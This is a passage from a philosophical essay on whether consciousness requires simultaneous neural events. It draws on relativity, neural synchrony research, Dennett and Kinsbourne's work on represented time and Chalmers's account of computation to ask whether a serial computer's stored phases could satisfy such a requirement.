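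Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, expresses this difference formally. Bennett calls the physical facts that make up a conscious moment its ingredients, and considers two conditions that they might meet within a window of time:

Occurrence: for every ingredient, there is an instant in the window at which it holds.

Co-instantiation: there is an instant in the window at which every ingredient holds.

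The two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "there is", but the second is stronger. The numbers that never exist together meet only the first. Bennett also proved that the difference disappears if each ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends. By then they are all true together, even if they became true at different times.

The longer a system's states persist, the more easily it can meet a requirement of simultaneity. Bennett estimates that a configuration of activity in the cortex lasts about 10 to 100 milliseconds. A number in a computer's memory lasts until something overwrites it or the power fails, so a serial processor can hold millions of phases at once even though it updates them one at a time.

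Bennett defines co-instantiation as a condition on states, and stored phases could satisfy it. But Bennett's argument about a data centre concerns events, because it is that the hardware updates only a fraction of the model's activations in any clock cycle. Anyone who says that a serial computer lacks the simultaneity of a brain has to explain why these updates should count and the stored values should not. Relying on the stored values raises a different problem, since they continue to exist together even if the processor does nothing with them.

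### Relativity and distant events

Under special relativity, whether two distant events are exactly simultaneous depends on the observer. Sinhababu (2023), in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, retells Einstein's example of two lightning bolts striking a railway line, one ahead of a fast train and one an equal distance behind it. The bolts strike at the same moment for a farmer standing beside the track, but the bolt ahead strikes first for a passenger who passes the farmer at that moment. Neither is mistaken, because the passenger has already allowed for the light's travel time.

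If two events are simultaneous for one observer and a distance Δx apart, then for another observer who moves at speed v along the line between them, the difference in time is:

Δt′ = γvΔx/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, and light covers that distance in 0.5 nanoseconds. Suppose two spikes on opposite sides of a brain are simultaneous for someone at rest beside it. For an observer moving along the line between them at 0.9 of the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is about 2.29, so the spikes are 2.29 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 1 nanosecond, apart, which is a millionth of a millisecond. To see them a full millisecond apart, the observer would have to travel within about one part in eight trillion of the speed of light. Observers can disagree about the order of two events only if light could not have travelled from one to the other in the time between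 them. In a brain, they can therefore disagree only about events that are less than half a nanosecond apart for someone at rest beside it.

Neuroscientists can ignore such differences. In *Relativity, simultaneity, minds and brains* (2016), Pruss pointed out that they could matter for beings with larger and faster brains. A large computer is both larger and faster than a human brain. Light takes about 333 nanoseconds to cross a data centre 100 metres wide, which is 333 cycles of a 1 GHz clock. Observers could therefore disagree about which of two operations at opposite ends of the building came first, even if the operations were 300 clock cycles apart.

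### Could experience depend on exact simultaneity?

Even a tiny disagreement matters if exact simultaneity is part of what makes an experience what it is. Pruss has used this point in several blog posts to argue against physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. One premise of *An argument for dualism from Special Relativity and unity of consciousness* (2025) is that there is always an absolute fact about whether two conscious states are simultaneous. The other is that there isn't always such a fact if the mind is physical. To support the second premise, Pruss imagines two conscious states that depend on different brain regions and overlap for only a picosecond. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time. If the regions are far enough apart compared with this distance, the states overlap for some observers and not for others.

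Pruss bases the first premise on the unity of consciousness. Someone who feels cold and sees red at the same time seems to have a single experience of both, and whether a person has an experience shouldn't depend on an observer's motion. Pruss holds this tentatively, citing split-brain patients as a reason for doubt, and thinks a physicalist should attack this premise. A commenter on the 2016 post suggested that when two experiences occur within about a tenth of a second of each other, there may be no fact about which came first. Pruss found it hard to see how that could be vague, but has elsewhere shared the worry that there may be no precise stream of consciousness.

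The argument does little to undermine a theory that requires more than a momentary overlap. Suppose that activity in two regions overlaps for longer than light takes to travel between them. Each activity then begins more than that length of time before the other ends. All observers agree on the order of events that far apart in time, so they all agree that the two activities overlap. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so two spikes in one brain that overlap for even a thousandth of their length overlap for every observer. Only overlaps shorter than half a nanosecond are in doubt, and a physicalist could accept that nothing then determines whether the experiences were simultaneous.

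Dualism may not help either. Sinhababu uses the definition in Geoffrey Lee's *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007), on which some mental events or substances are fundamental and nothing non-mental constitutes them. Sinhababu argues that even experiences of this kind must be located where their physical correlates are, because an experience and its correlate are simultaneous for every observer, and under relativity, only events in the same place can be. If this is right, two non-physical experiences with correlates in different parts of the brain are also in different places, and observers can disagree about their timing too. A dualist who wants absolute simultaneity would have to deny that experiences have locations in space.

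Other philosophers question whether an experience can exist at an instant at all. Power (2010), in *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, argues from relativity that experiences extend over time. Builes and Impagnatiello, in *Experience and Time*, report that Lee argued for a similar conclusion in 2014 on the grounds that neural firings take time, so experiences that depend on them plausibly do too. Builes and Impagnatiello themselves disagree with the common view that basic experiences have a minimum duration. They imagine two identical people looking at identical red walls, and a bomb that destroys one of them immediately after noon. If an experience had to continue past noon to exist at noon, whether that person was conscious at noon would depend on whether the bomb later exploded. Their argument leaves instantaneous experience possible, but because it concerns duration,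 it does not show that such an experience would need exactly simultaneous events in different places.

A physicalist can also separate the time of experience from physical time. In *Special Relativity and physicalism* (2017), Pruss describes a universe with four dimensions of space, in which a copy of Napoleon's whole life exists at one instant. The fourth spatial dimension takes the place of time, and every cause and effect in Napoleon's life has a counterpart along it. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states depend on their causal roles, would plausibly say that the copy has Napoleon's mental life, with its experiences in the same order. Physical simultaneity would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for simultaneity in experience. One commenter objected that causation may require time, in which case nothing in the copy would cause anything. This objection is strong enough to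 make the example a poor foundation for functionalism, though someone who is already a functionalist may accept the example's conclusion.

### Conduction delays and zero-lag synchrony

The speed of nerve fibres limits timing in the brain far more than the speed of light does. Bennett used published measurements of the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, from 15 primates of 14 species. The one-way travel times are estimated from fibre thickness, since thicker fibres conduct faster. Along a fibre of median thickness, a signal would take more than 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle at 40 Hz, in four of the 15 animals. Even along the fast fibres, it would take more than 5 milliseconds in ten of them. The largest brain was 148 times as heavy as the smallest, but travel times varied only about threefold.

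Despite such delays, distant neurons sometimes fire synchronously. *Short Conduction Delays Cause Inhibition Rather than Excitation to Favor Synchrony* reports that neurons in the left and right visual cortex of cats synchronised at 40 to 50 Hz with zero phase lag, although signals between them took 4 to 6 milliseconds, about a sixth to a third of a cycle. Cutting the corpus callosum disrupted the synchrony, so it depended on the connection between the hemispheres. In slices of hippocampus, two sites up to 4 millimetres apart synchronised to within a millisecond, even though the delay between them could have been as long as 14 milliseconds. In 1997, Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues also reported zero-lag synchrony between visual and parietal areas, and between parietal and motor areas, in awake cats.

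Neurons that synchronise in this way cannot be reacting to each other's latest spike, which hasn't arrived yet. One explanation is dynamical relaying, which Raul Vicente and colleagues proposed in 2008. Two areas exchange signals with a third area between them, the relay. If signals take 8 milliseconds to travel between the relay and each outer area, the relay's signals reach both at the same moment and push their rhythms in the same direction. The outer areas' signals also reach the relay together. The two outer areas can therefore stay in step even though every signal is delayed, and the relay itself may fire at a different time.

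A simpler explanation for zero-lag synchrony between two areas would be that a third area drives both without receiving signals back. Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs*, found this arrangement unreliable, contrary to what many researchers believed. They found that relaying, in which the third area also receives signals from the other two, best withstood noise and differences between the areas. *Theta Band Zero-Lag Long-Range Cortical Synchronization via Hippocampal Dynamical Relaying* proposes the hippocampus as a relay for the slower theta rhythm. Relaying may not be the only way to produce near-zero lag. In the simulations of *Self-Organized Near-Zero-Lag Synchronization Induced by Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity in Cortical Populations*, one population influenced another without receiving signals back, and the two still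 came close to zero lag once their synapses could strengthen or weaken according to spike timing.

These models show how zero-lag synchrony could arise, but not how common it is. Viriyopase, Bojak and colleagues (2012), in *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks*, noted that recordings from single neurons and small regions also showed synchronisation with non-zero lags. Some recordings would therefore support a theory that required distant neurons to fire within a millisecond of each other, while others would count against it.

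In the cat recordings, a spike in the left hemisphere cannot affect the right hemisphere for at least 4 milliseconds, so two spikes with zero lag cannot influence each other at the moment they occur. Earlier signals synchronized them. If their coincidence has any effect of its own in the network, that effect occurs later, at a neuron that receives both spikes.

### Coincidence detection

When a spike reaches a neuron, it changes the neuron's voltage, and the change fades over the following milliseconds. If a second spike arrives before the first change has faded, the two changes add up. The time between the spikes therefore determines how much their effects overlap, and the integration window is the longest gap at which the overlap is still large enough to matter.

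A simplified neuron shows how this works. Suppose that each incoming spike raises the voltage by 1 unit, that the rise decays exponentially with a time constant τ, and that the neuron fires at 1.5 units. If the second spike arrives after a gap g, the voltage reaches:

V = 1 + exp(−g/τ)

The neuron fires if exp(−g/τ) is at least 0.5, where g is the gap between two input spikes and τ is the neuron's time constant, so the gap can be at most 0.69τ. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, this window is 6.9 milliseconds, or 100 degrees of a 40 Hz cycle. With a time constant of 2 milliseconds, it is 1.4 milliseconds, or 20 degrees. Two spikes 5 milliseconds apart would make the first neuron fire but not the second. A higher threshold would also narrow the window.

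In 1996, Peter König, Andreas Engel and Wolf Singer used this kind of difference to distinguish two ways a neuron can operate. If its window is long compared with the usual interval between its spikes, the neuron acts as an integrator, adding up inputs largely regardless of when they arrive. If the window is short, it acts as a coincidence detector and responds mainly to inputs that arrive together. They argued that cortical neurons may often be coincidence detectors, as Singer's answer to Shadlen and Movshon requires. *Zero-Lag Synchronization Despite Inhomogeneities in a Relay System* likewise states that synchronised networks have a greater impact on the networks they target.

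Estimates of an integration window depend on what the experimenter treats as the receiver. Bennett cites perceptual experiments that suggest windows of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, varying with the task. Those experiments measure when a person treats two stimuli as belonging together, which involves many neurons and several stages of processing. They can't show whether a single cortical neuron would respond differently to two inputs arriving 5 milliseconds apart than to the same inputs arriving together. Millisecond synchrony among neurons also doesn't imply that a conscious moment lasts for a millisecond.

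### Three readings of a synchrony requirement

A theorist who says that consciousness requires synchrony could mean at least three things. On the *co-occurrence reading*, the neural events must coincide in real time, exactly or within a tolerance. On the *reader-effect reading*, their signals must all arrive within the same integration window of whatever receives them. On the *relational reading*, only the phase relations and their influence on later states matter, however a system implements them.

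The neurons at 3 and 8 milliseconds from their receiver show how the first two readings differ. If they fire together, they satisfy the co-occurrence reading, but their signals arrive 5 milliseconds apart and may fail the reader-effect reading. If the farther neuron fires 5 milliseconds before the nearer one, their signals arrive together and satisfy the reader-effect reading, but the firings may fail the co-occurrence reading. A simulation that takes an hour to compute one cycle can satisfy the relational reading by preserving all the phase relations, even if no two updates occur within a millisecond of each other.

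Bennett states the co-occurrence reading most explicitly, requiring the ingredients of an experience to be "simultaneously true at one objective instant". Engel and Singer's emphasis on millisecond precision also favours this reading, but they were describing a mechanism, and precise firing might matter to them only because of its effect on other neurons. Singer's reply about spikes that arrive together points to the reader-effect reading. Communication through coherence does too, because it allows a constant lag between sender and receiver, and the travel time may require exactly that lag.

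Crick and Koch's "semi-synchronous" oscillations allow some tolerance, but the effect they proposed on short-term memory suggests that they too cared about what the synchrony does. Von der Malsburg's wording is closest to the relational reading, since he wanted a way to express relations between active cells. But his mechanism used correlations in the fine timing of real signals, and he didn't discuss whether a stored number could replace them. Workspace theorists identify consciousness with the availability of information, so they could accept the relational reading if the phase relations make the information available. The phase-locking value also measures only a relation.

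The reader-effect reading is the hardest to apply to a digital computer, because it is unclear what should count as the receiver's window. A processor that updates an oscillator reads the other phases from memory one after another and adds their influences to a running total, which keeps each contribution until the sum is complete. If the window is however long the receiver keeps its inputs, the program satisfies this reading at any speed. But a coincidence detector responds more strongly when its signals arrive close together, whereas the processor computes the same total whether the readings are a nanosecond or a minute apart. Only the timing that the stored phases represent affects its answer.

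## Representing events as simultaneous without simultaneous signals

A stored phase can give the time of a simulated event, regardless of when the processor wrote it. Something similar may happen in the brain. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that the brain can represent two events as simultaneous, or one as earlier than the other, without using signals that stand in the same temporal relation. If they are right, an experience of simultaneity does not require simultaneous neural events. But their argument is about when events seem to happen, and it would take further steps to draw conclusions from it about binding or about what makes a state conscious.

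### Dated letters and film editing

Dennett and Kinsbourne distinguish the time a signal represents from the time it occurs. Their example is the British Empire before the telegraph. British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them. If a commander in Calcutta heard of the battle on day 35 and of the treaty on day 40, he could still tell from the dates on the letters that the treaty came first, even though news of it arrived second.

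A represented phase works like the date on a letter. Dennett and Kinsbourne admit that neurons have no calendar, but the brain could sometimes manage without one. If all the signals reaching a point travel the same route at the same speed, subtracting a constant from their arrival time gives their departure time. Dennett and Kinsbourne think a method they call content-sensitive settling is more biologically plausible. A film editor whose soundtrack has lost its time markings can slide it along the pictures until the bangs and slams line up. An editor who knew no Japanese could do this for a Japanese film, and could finish scene three before starting scene two. The brain might similarly align sights with sounds by looking for the best match between the two streams of signals.

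### No single finish line

If all signals reached a single place in the brain where consciousness happens, a person would experience events in the order their signals arrived there, whatever the signals' timing along the way. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this imagined place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that everything a person perceives must pass through the pineal gland. Few neuroscientists believe in such a place, but Dennett and Kinsbourne think many still reason as if it existed.

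Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate the difficulty with a measurement by Ernst Pöppel. People press a button 30 to 40 milliseconds sooner in response to a sound than to a light, which is about the time sound takes to travel 10 metres. If a flash and a bang occur together 10 metres away, the signal from the bang should therefore catch up with the signal from the flash somewhere between the sense organs and the finger. But Pöppel measured the button press, and the experience presumably came earlier. The sound signal may reach one brain area before the light signal and another area after it. Unless one area has a special status, the order of arrival cannot determine which the person experiences first. Dennett and Kinsbourne hold that no area has that status. Once some part of the brain has detected a colour or a movement, nothing needs to detect it again for an inner observer.

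The cutaneous rabbit, an illusion that Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick reported in 1972, makes the order of experience even harder to determine. Mechanical tappers deliver a rhythmic series of taps to a person's arm, for example five at the wrist, then two near the elbow. The person feels evenly spaced taps, as if a small animal were hopping up the arm. The second tap seems to land beyond the wrist, although nothing has yet touched the elbow. The brain can't predict where the later taps will fall, so it must work out the position of the earlier ones after the later signals arrive.

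This could happen in two ways. The brain might delay the experience until it has revised the positions, so that the person feels hops from the start. Or the person might feel five taps at the wrist and then misremember them as hops. Dennett and Kinsbourne call the first kind of revision Stalinesque, after show trials, and the second Orwellian, after the rewriting of history in *1984*. Both accounts predict the same reports. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that, over a few hundred milliseconds, there may be no fact about which is correct.

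Several commentators found this conclusion too strong, and some accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, meaning that they treated a question as empty merely because nobody can answer it. They replied in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992) that conscious experiences are real events with a time and a place, but only to a certain precision. Similarly, the British Empire learned of the truce some time between 24 December 1814 and the middle of January, and there is no more exact answer to find because the Empire consisted only of its officials and institutions.

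The cutaneous rabbit illusion is weaker evidence than this argument may suggest. It shows that the brain can revise a tap's apparent location after the tap has occurred, but not that experiences occur in a different order from the neural events that produce them, because on the Stalinesque account the two orders are the same.

### Mellor's objection and two limits

A person can see a red square without anything in the brain being red or square, but the philosopher Hugh Mellor argued in 1981 that time is an exception, because "perceptions of temporal order need temporally ordered perceptions". On his account, someone who sees one event precede another must see the first, and that perception must then affect the perception of the second, making the second event look later. Since causes precede their effects, the perceptions must occur in the order in which the events seem to occur.

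Dennett and Kinsbourne answer that the brain only has to proceed on the assumption that A came before B, which it can reach whichever signal arrives first, as the commander in Calcutta does. Mellor could object that the commander infers the order and doesn't see it. The answer therefore works only if perceiving order is itself a kind of inference. Dennett and Kinsbourne believe it is, but not everyone agrees. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in a work also called *Experience and Time*, argues that the order and timing of experiences cannot systematically differ from the order and timing of what is experienced.

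Dennett and Kinsbourne partly agree with Mellor and accept two limits on the brain's freedom. One is that real timing matters until the brain has made the relevant discrimination. On a cinema screen, a spot moving right may differ from a spot moving left only in the order of two frames. To tell them apart, some circuit must receive signals whose timing still reflects that order. In rabbits, cells in the retina already detect the direction. Once a circuit has detected it, the message "moving right" can travel to the rest of the brain at any speed and by any route.

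This would explain why Robert Efron found in 1973 that people could easily distinguish pairs of sounds that differed only in the order of their two parts, even at intervals too short for them to say which part came first. According to Arstila's *Time markers and temporal illusions*, the usual threshold for judging the order of two stimuli is 30 to 40 milliseconds, but people can order stimuli only 2 to 5 milliseconds apart if the difference shows up as something else, such as a direction of motion or a change in loudness.

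The need to act in time sets the other limit. A message that a missile took off at 6:04:23.678 remains accurate, but it may be useless by 6:05. Before the deadline, the brain can process its signals in any order. The deadline depends on the task, and can be years away for someone writing a memoir.

A digital computer is subject to the same limits when it interacts with the outside world. A program that steers a robot has to get the order of the camera's frames right and brake in time. Neither requires the processor to update two stored phases at the same time. If an oscillator network runs in a closed simulation, even the deadlines are in simulated time, so they slow down with everything else in the simulation.

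In their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne also conceded that some tasks may need signals to occur in the same order as the events they represent. They regarded this as a matter of engineering, since keeping the signals in that order might be the only practical way to do the task, even though the order doesn't give the signals their meaning.

### Colour before motion

Whether the brain uses the freedom that Dennett and Kinsbourne describe is an empirical question. Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki published the most debated experiment on it in 1997. Volunteers watched a pattern that alternated rapidly between red and green and also between upward and downward motion, and said which colour went with which direction. Their answers suggested that they were pairing each colour with the motion shown about 100 milliseconds earlier, as Moutoussis (2012) recounts in *Asynchrony in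 Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention*. Later estimates of the interval range from 60 to 100 milliseconds.

Suppose, for example, that each colour and each direction lasts 250 milliseconds, and that upward motion starts 125 milliseconds before red appears. On the screen, red spends half its time with upward motion and half with downward motion, so there is no correct pairing to report. If people perceive colour 100 milliseconds sooner than motion, the red they perceive overlaps with perceived upward motion for 225 of its 250 milliseconds, and they will say that red goes with up. An experimenter can vary the phase between the two alternations to find the lag that best accounts for the answers.

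The same lag is a larger part of the cycle when the alternation is faster. At two cycles per second, a lag of 100 milliseconds is 72 degrees, but at one cycle every ten seconds it is less than 4 degrees and would hardly affect the pairing. If the alternation is too fast, people can't do the task at all.

Moutoussis and Zeki proposed that different parts of the visual cortex process colour and motion, that the colour system finishes first, and that people become aware of each feature when its own system finishes. They also found that people perceive orientation after colour but before motion, and that the timing differences between the three features are additive, as expected if each feature has its own processing time.

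Derek Arnold and colleagues tested the lag without asking people to pair colours with motions. After people watch rotation for a while, a stationary pattern seems to turn the other way. This after-effect can depend on colour if, say, red has always appeared with clockwise rotation. If the brain paired colour and motion as they occur on the screen, the after-effect should be strongest when the two alternate in phase and should vanish when they are 90 degrees out of phase. They instead found the shift expected from a lag between colour and motion. This makes it unlikely that the lag is just a product of how people answer. The result is less direct evidence about when people become aware of each feature, since neurons might adapt to a pairing even if the person is not aware of it.

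### Time markers

In 2002, Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston proposed instead that the brain judges the timing of events by *time markers*, which are representations of salient moments that it extracts from early neural activity, long before it has worked out what happened. Colour and motion might then take equally long to perceive, and the error would come from how the brain matches their markers.

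Nishida and Johnston argue that the error arises because the two changes differ in kind. The brain needs to compare two moments to detect a change from red to green, but three to detect a reversal of direction, since it has to know where the object was, where it turned and where it went next. They call the first a transition and the second a turning point, and argue that the brain has trouble locating turning points. In support, they found no difference in how fast people reacted to the two changes, and the lag reversed when they made the colour vary gradually and the position jump.

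Moutoussis finds the proposal speculative. On a monitor, the third frame adds only about 14 milliseconds, far less than the lag. People also mispair colour with orientation, although both change by simple transitions. The experiment that reversed the lag used a different task, in which people matched a position to a direction of colour change. *Perceptual asynchrony for motion* adds that a lag can appear between two kinds of motion, which should have the same kind of marker. These results show that the distinction between transitions and turning points can't be the whole explanation, but they don't rule out other kinds of time marker.

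### Brain time and event time

The dispute is usually described as being between two views. On the *brain-time view*, people experience events in the order in which the brain finishes processing them. On the *event-time view*, people experience events in the order in which they occurred, as far as the brain can reconstruct it. Moutoussis and Zeki hold the first view, and Nishida and Johnston hold the second.

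In *Defense of the brain time view*, Arstila (2015) argues that the experiments do not show which of the two views is right. Reaction times might fail to show the lag because a fast response can use an early part of the neural signal, while a careful judgement of timing uses a later part. Turning points might also take longer to locate on the brain-time view. Arstila points out that both views need a mechanism that compares the real timing of neural activity. They disagree about how early in processing the comparison happens and whether its result describes the world or the brain's own representations.

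Arstila also shows that "event-time view" covers two different ideas. With time markers, the brain records when something happened separately from processing what happened, so the experienced order could differ from the neural order. With content-sensitive settling, the brain may align the signals before any experience occurs. People adapt to a constant lag between sights and sounds, and one explanation is that the brain realigns the signals at an early stage. In that case, the experienced order would match both the order of events and the order of the underlying neural activity. Content-sensitive settling, the mechanism Dennett and Kinsbourne preferred, is therefore compatible with the view they used it to oppose.

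The brain-time view fits the co-occurrence reading of a synchrony requirement better than the event-time view does, because on the brain-time view people experience features together when the brain finishes processing them together. But the experiments measure lags of tens of milliseconds, averaged over many alternations, and cannot show that anything has to coincide to within a millisecond. Simultaneous processing also would not be enough for an experience *of* simultaneity. As Arstila notes, paraphrasing William James, a succession of experiences is not an experience of succession, which the brain has to represent separately. The same should apply to experiences that occur together.

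Even if human brains rely on the order of their own processing to represent the timing of events, Dennett and Kinsbourne's claim that there are other ways to do so would still hold. A computer that attaches a time to each stored event uses one of them.

### Does the same freedom apply to binding?

In Singer's hypothesis of binding by synchrony, simultaneous spikes represent features as belonging to the same object, rather than events as happening at the same time. When someone sees a red square, for example, neurons that respond to its redness would fire in synchrony with neurons that respond to its squareness, and this shared timing would carry the information that both features belong to one thing.

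People's judgements of simultaneity and binding can differ even for a single stimulus. *A paradox of temporal perception revealed by a stimulus oscillating in colour and orientation* reports an experiment with a pattern that alternated in both features. People judged whether the two changes were simultaneous with an accuracy of generally within 10 milliseconds, but their judgements of which colour went with which orientation were biased by up to 50 milliseconds. The paper proposes that these pairings depend on how well the responses of colour-selective and orientation-selective neurons match over time. If so, a person can correctly judge that two changes happened together and still pair the wrong features. An argument that the brain is free in how it represents simultaneity therefore doesn't automatically apply to binding.

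The general principle behind Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument does cover it. They quote the psychologist William Uttal's statement that "any candidate code can represent any perceptual dimension". If that is right, synchrony is one way to represent that features belong together. Others could include raised firing rates, as Roelfsema proposes, and stored phases, which KomplexNet used to mark the pixels of each handwritten digit.

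But a code also needs something that responds to it. A neuron that detects coincidences fires when spikes arrive together. If the same spikes arrived over an hour, it would not fire, even if each one came with a perfect record of its intended phase. An engineer who replaces spike timing with stored numbers therefore has to replace the receivers too, for example with a program that computes the sine of a phase difference. A system can use another carrier for binding if the whole system changes, but changing only the timing of a brain's spikes would change how its neurons respond.

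It is also uncertain how much binding in the brain depends on synchrony. In *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*, Zeki (2015) compares the visual system to a computer chip without a central clock, in which each circuit starts as soon as its inputs are ready. If the brain waited for the colour and motion systems to finish before combining their results, people would not mispair colour and motion. Zeki suggests that the brain combines different kinds of feature only after people have perceived them, and outside the visual areas. Synchrony could still link cells that respond to the same kind of feature, such as the orientation of lines, which was the subject of much of the early evidence from cats. But the pairing experiments did not measure synchrony between neurons, so they are only indirect evidence against its role in joining colour to motion.

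### Does it apply to consciousness itself?

A theorist might grant all of this and still hold that a content becomes conscious only when the neurons that carry it fire in synchrony. This claim is about when the signals occur, whatever they represent. The brain might be free to represent any event at any time and still need real synchrony for any of its representations to be conscious. Bennett's requirement of co-instantiation is a claim of this kind, so the distinction between represented time and the time of the signal does not refute it.

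Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss a similar view, that a content becomes conscious when the brain changes state. They say there is much to recommend it and cite Crick and Koch's 1990 paper as an example. But they object to the further step of treating the exact times of these changes as the order of experience. An outside scientist might record which content changed state first, but that order would have no bearing on what the person experiences unless the person's own brain could detect it too. Someone can think that synchrony makes contents conscious without taking this further step.

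Dennett and Kinsbourne have another argument, which is a bigger problem for such a theory. In their reply to commentators, they use the name "property K" for whatever distinguishes conscious events from unconscious ones. When someone thinks of a pink elephant, different parts of the brain may generate "pink" and "elephant" at slightly different times, and something has to bind the two together. If property K has a sharp onset, it should make sense to ask whether "pink" became conscious before or after the binding. Dennett and Kinsbourne see no way to answer. A theorist would have to justify singling out one property as the mark of consciousness, and they think the only reasons available are its effects on binding, memory, speech and other behaviour. Those effects are spread over time, so they don't identify a single moment. Dennett and Kinsbourne's own candidate for property K, membership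 in whatever activity temporarily dominates the cortex, has no exact threshold.

If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, synchrony could matter to consciousness only through its effects, and another mechanism with the same effects would do just as well, as functionalists also hold. The philosopher Ned Block rejected the premise in a commentary on the 1992 paper, arguing that experience may involve more than the judgements people make about it, so that two systems could produce the same reports and differ in what they experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that any evidence for such a difference would have to come from the judgements of the people involved. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that an experiment could single out synchrony as property K, but it is a reason to doubt that synchrony is property K only for someone who already agrees that consciousness has no features beyond its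 effects.

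## The argument that correct phase relations are enough

Someone who thinks synchrony matters only for what it does can argue that a digital computer could satisfy a timing-based theory of consciousness. The argument has three premises:

Effects: synchrony matters to consciousness only because it changes which parts of a system influence which later states.

Reproduction: a program that updates stored phases by the right rule reproduces this pattern of influence.

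Organisation: consciousness depends only on the pattern of influence among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of.

If all three premises are true, represented phase can do everything a timing-based theory needs synchrony to do, and the relational reading is correct. The argument needs the organisation premise because someone might think that matching phases in a program, which affect numbers rather than neurons, can't do what synchrony does in a brain.

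The premise that synchrony matters for its effects suits Crick and Koch and the workspace theorists, but not Bennett, who requires co-instantiation. The conclusion is also limited, because a system could meet a theory's requirement for synchrony and still lack something else that consciousness needs. A small network that sorts pixels by phase is presumably such a system.

### What it takes to implement a computation

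Programmers write update rules to copy such effects, but a rule on paper has no effects, so the reproduction premise needs an account of how a rule relates to the voltages in a chip. The philosopher David Chalmers gives one in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993. On this account, a computation is an abstract description of a pattern of causes, and a physical system implements it if the system's own states cause one another in that pattern.

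Chalmers describes computations as combinatorial-state automata. The total state of such an automaton is a list of component states, and a rule determines each component's next state from the whole list. If a program stores the phases of two oscillators in whole degrees, each component has 360 possible states, and there are 129,600 possible lists. To implement the automaton, a machine needs a separate part for each component, normally a distinct physical region such as a memory location. Whenever the states of these parts correspond to one list, they must reliably cause the parts to enter the states that correspond to the next list.

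The word "whenever" covers all 129,600 lists, including those that never occur. In the earlier two-oscillator example, A moved from 0 to 0.421 because B was at 1 radian. If B had been at 2 radians, the same program would have moved A to 0.455.

Chalmers insisted on these unrealised cases to answer Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that even a rock implements every finite automaton. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B every minute for seven minutes. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so Putnam could label its states during the odd minutes "A" and its states during the even minutes "B". The rock then alternates as required. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that the labels fit only one history. A slight change in the surroundings could have put the rock into a state without a label, and the labels do not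 specify what it would do next.

Chalmers also repaired Putnam's argument. He showed that an object containing a clock and a dial can be labelled so that it implements any automaton that has no inputs and whose states have no components. The clock reliably runs through a series of states, and the dial stays where someone sets it. This is why Chalmers requires states with components. An automaton with 1,000 components of ten states each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of component states, and a rock has practically no chance of making the correct transition from every one.

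The same requirement distinguishes a simulation of synchrony from a display of it. A computer could look up precomputed phases by step number and show two oscillators synchronizing, but neither oscillator would influence the other, and changing one phase would not alter later phases. A replayed recording fails the requirement for the same reason. A running Kuramoto simulation meets it because each oscillator's phase affects the later phases of the others.

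### Phases that have effects

Chalmers's conditions don't refer to what a state means, so whether a computer meets them depends on what a number does, not on whether a programmer calls it a phase.

Suppose an engineer adds a routine to an ordinary image-recognition network. The routine calculates a phase for each unit from its activity and writes the result to a log. An analyst who opens the log might find perfect synchrony among the units that respond to one object. But deleting the routine would not change the network's answers, because nothing in the network depends on the log. These phases therefore play no part in the pattern of influence.

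An engineer can test whether the stored phases affect anything else in the computation by altering them mid-run and checking what changes. KomplexNet's phases would pass this test, but KuraNet's affect only one another. KuraNet would therefore not satisfy a theory in which synchrony opens a channel between brain areas or activates a memory.

The question also arises for brains. A neuron responds to spikes, not to the phase-locking value in an experimenter's computer. If Schneider and others are right that coherence between two areas can be a by-product of communication, the phase relation in such a brain is more like the engineer's log than the phases in KomplexNet.

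### One processor for every interaction

Neurons act on one another through their synapses, whereas in serial execution stored phases affect one another only through the processor, which reads one number and writes another. A thought experiment in Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* covers this case, though he does not discuss a central processor in quite these terms.

Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron in a person's brain with a tiny demon that receives and sends the same signals. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbours, recording both neurons' states on slips of paper. The merging continues until a single demon moves around the skull updating billions of slips, each lying where its neuron used to be. When one slip affects the demon and the demon then changes another, Chalmers counts this as the first slip acting on the second. He calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator",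 whose job a simple look-up table could do. He likewise holds that when an ordinary computer simulates a brain neuron by neuron, the voltages that store the neurons' states really do cause changes in one another.

The demon updates one slip at a time, so if Chalmers is right, a system can keep its pattern of influence even when no two of its updates are simultaneous.

A critic could answer that the pattern has changed, because every influence now passes through the processor. If the processor fails, everything stops, whereas a brain can lose a neuron and carry on. Chalmers's definition leaves this difference out because it compares only the components' states before and after each step. That is a choice about which details count as organisation, and nothing in the definition shows that it is the right one for consciousness.

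### Order, duration and uniform slowing

Chalmers's definition requires one state to cause the next but sets no time limit, so an update step can count as one transition whether it takes 40 nanoseconds or two minutes. The model still represents durations as numbers of steps, such as the 21-step delays in KuraNet.

Chalmers allows for a version in continuous time, with differential equations in place of separate transitions. The Kuramoto equation is of this kind, and since it contains rates of change, it might seem to bring real durations back. But suppose everything happens k times more slowly. If t is the original time and s = kt is the new time, the equation becomes:

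dθᵢ/ds = ωᵢ/k + Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼ/k) sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

This is another Kuramoto equation, with every natural frequency and coupling divided by k. The phases go through the same values in the same order, and the oscillators synchronise after the same number of cycles.

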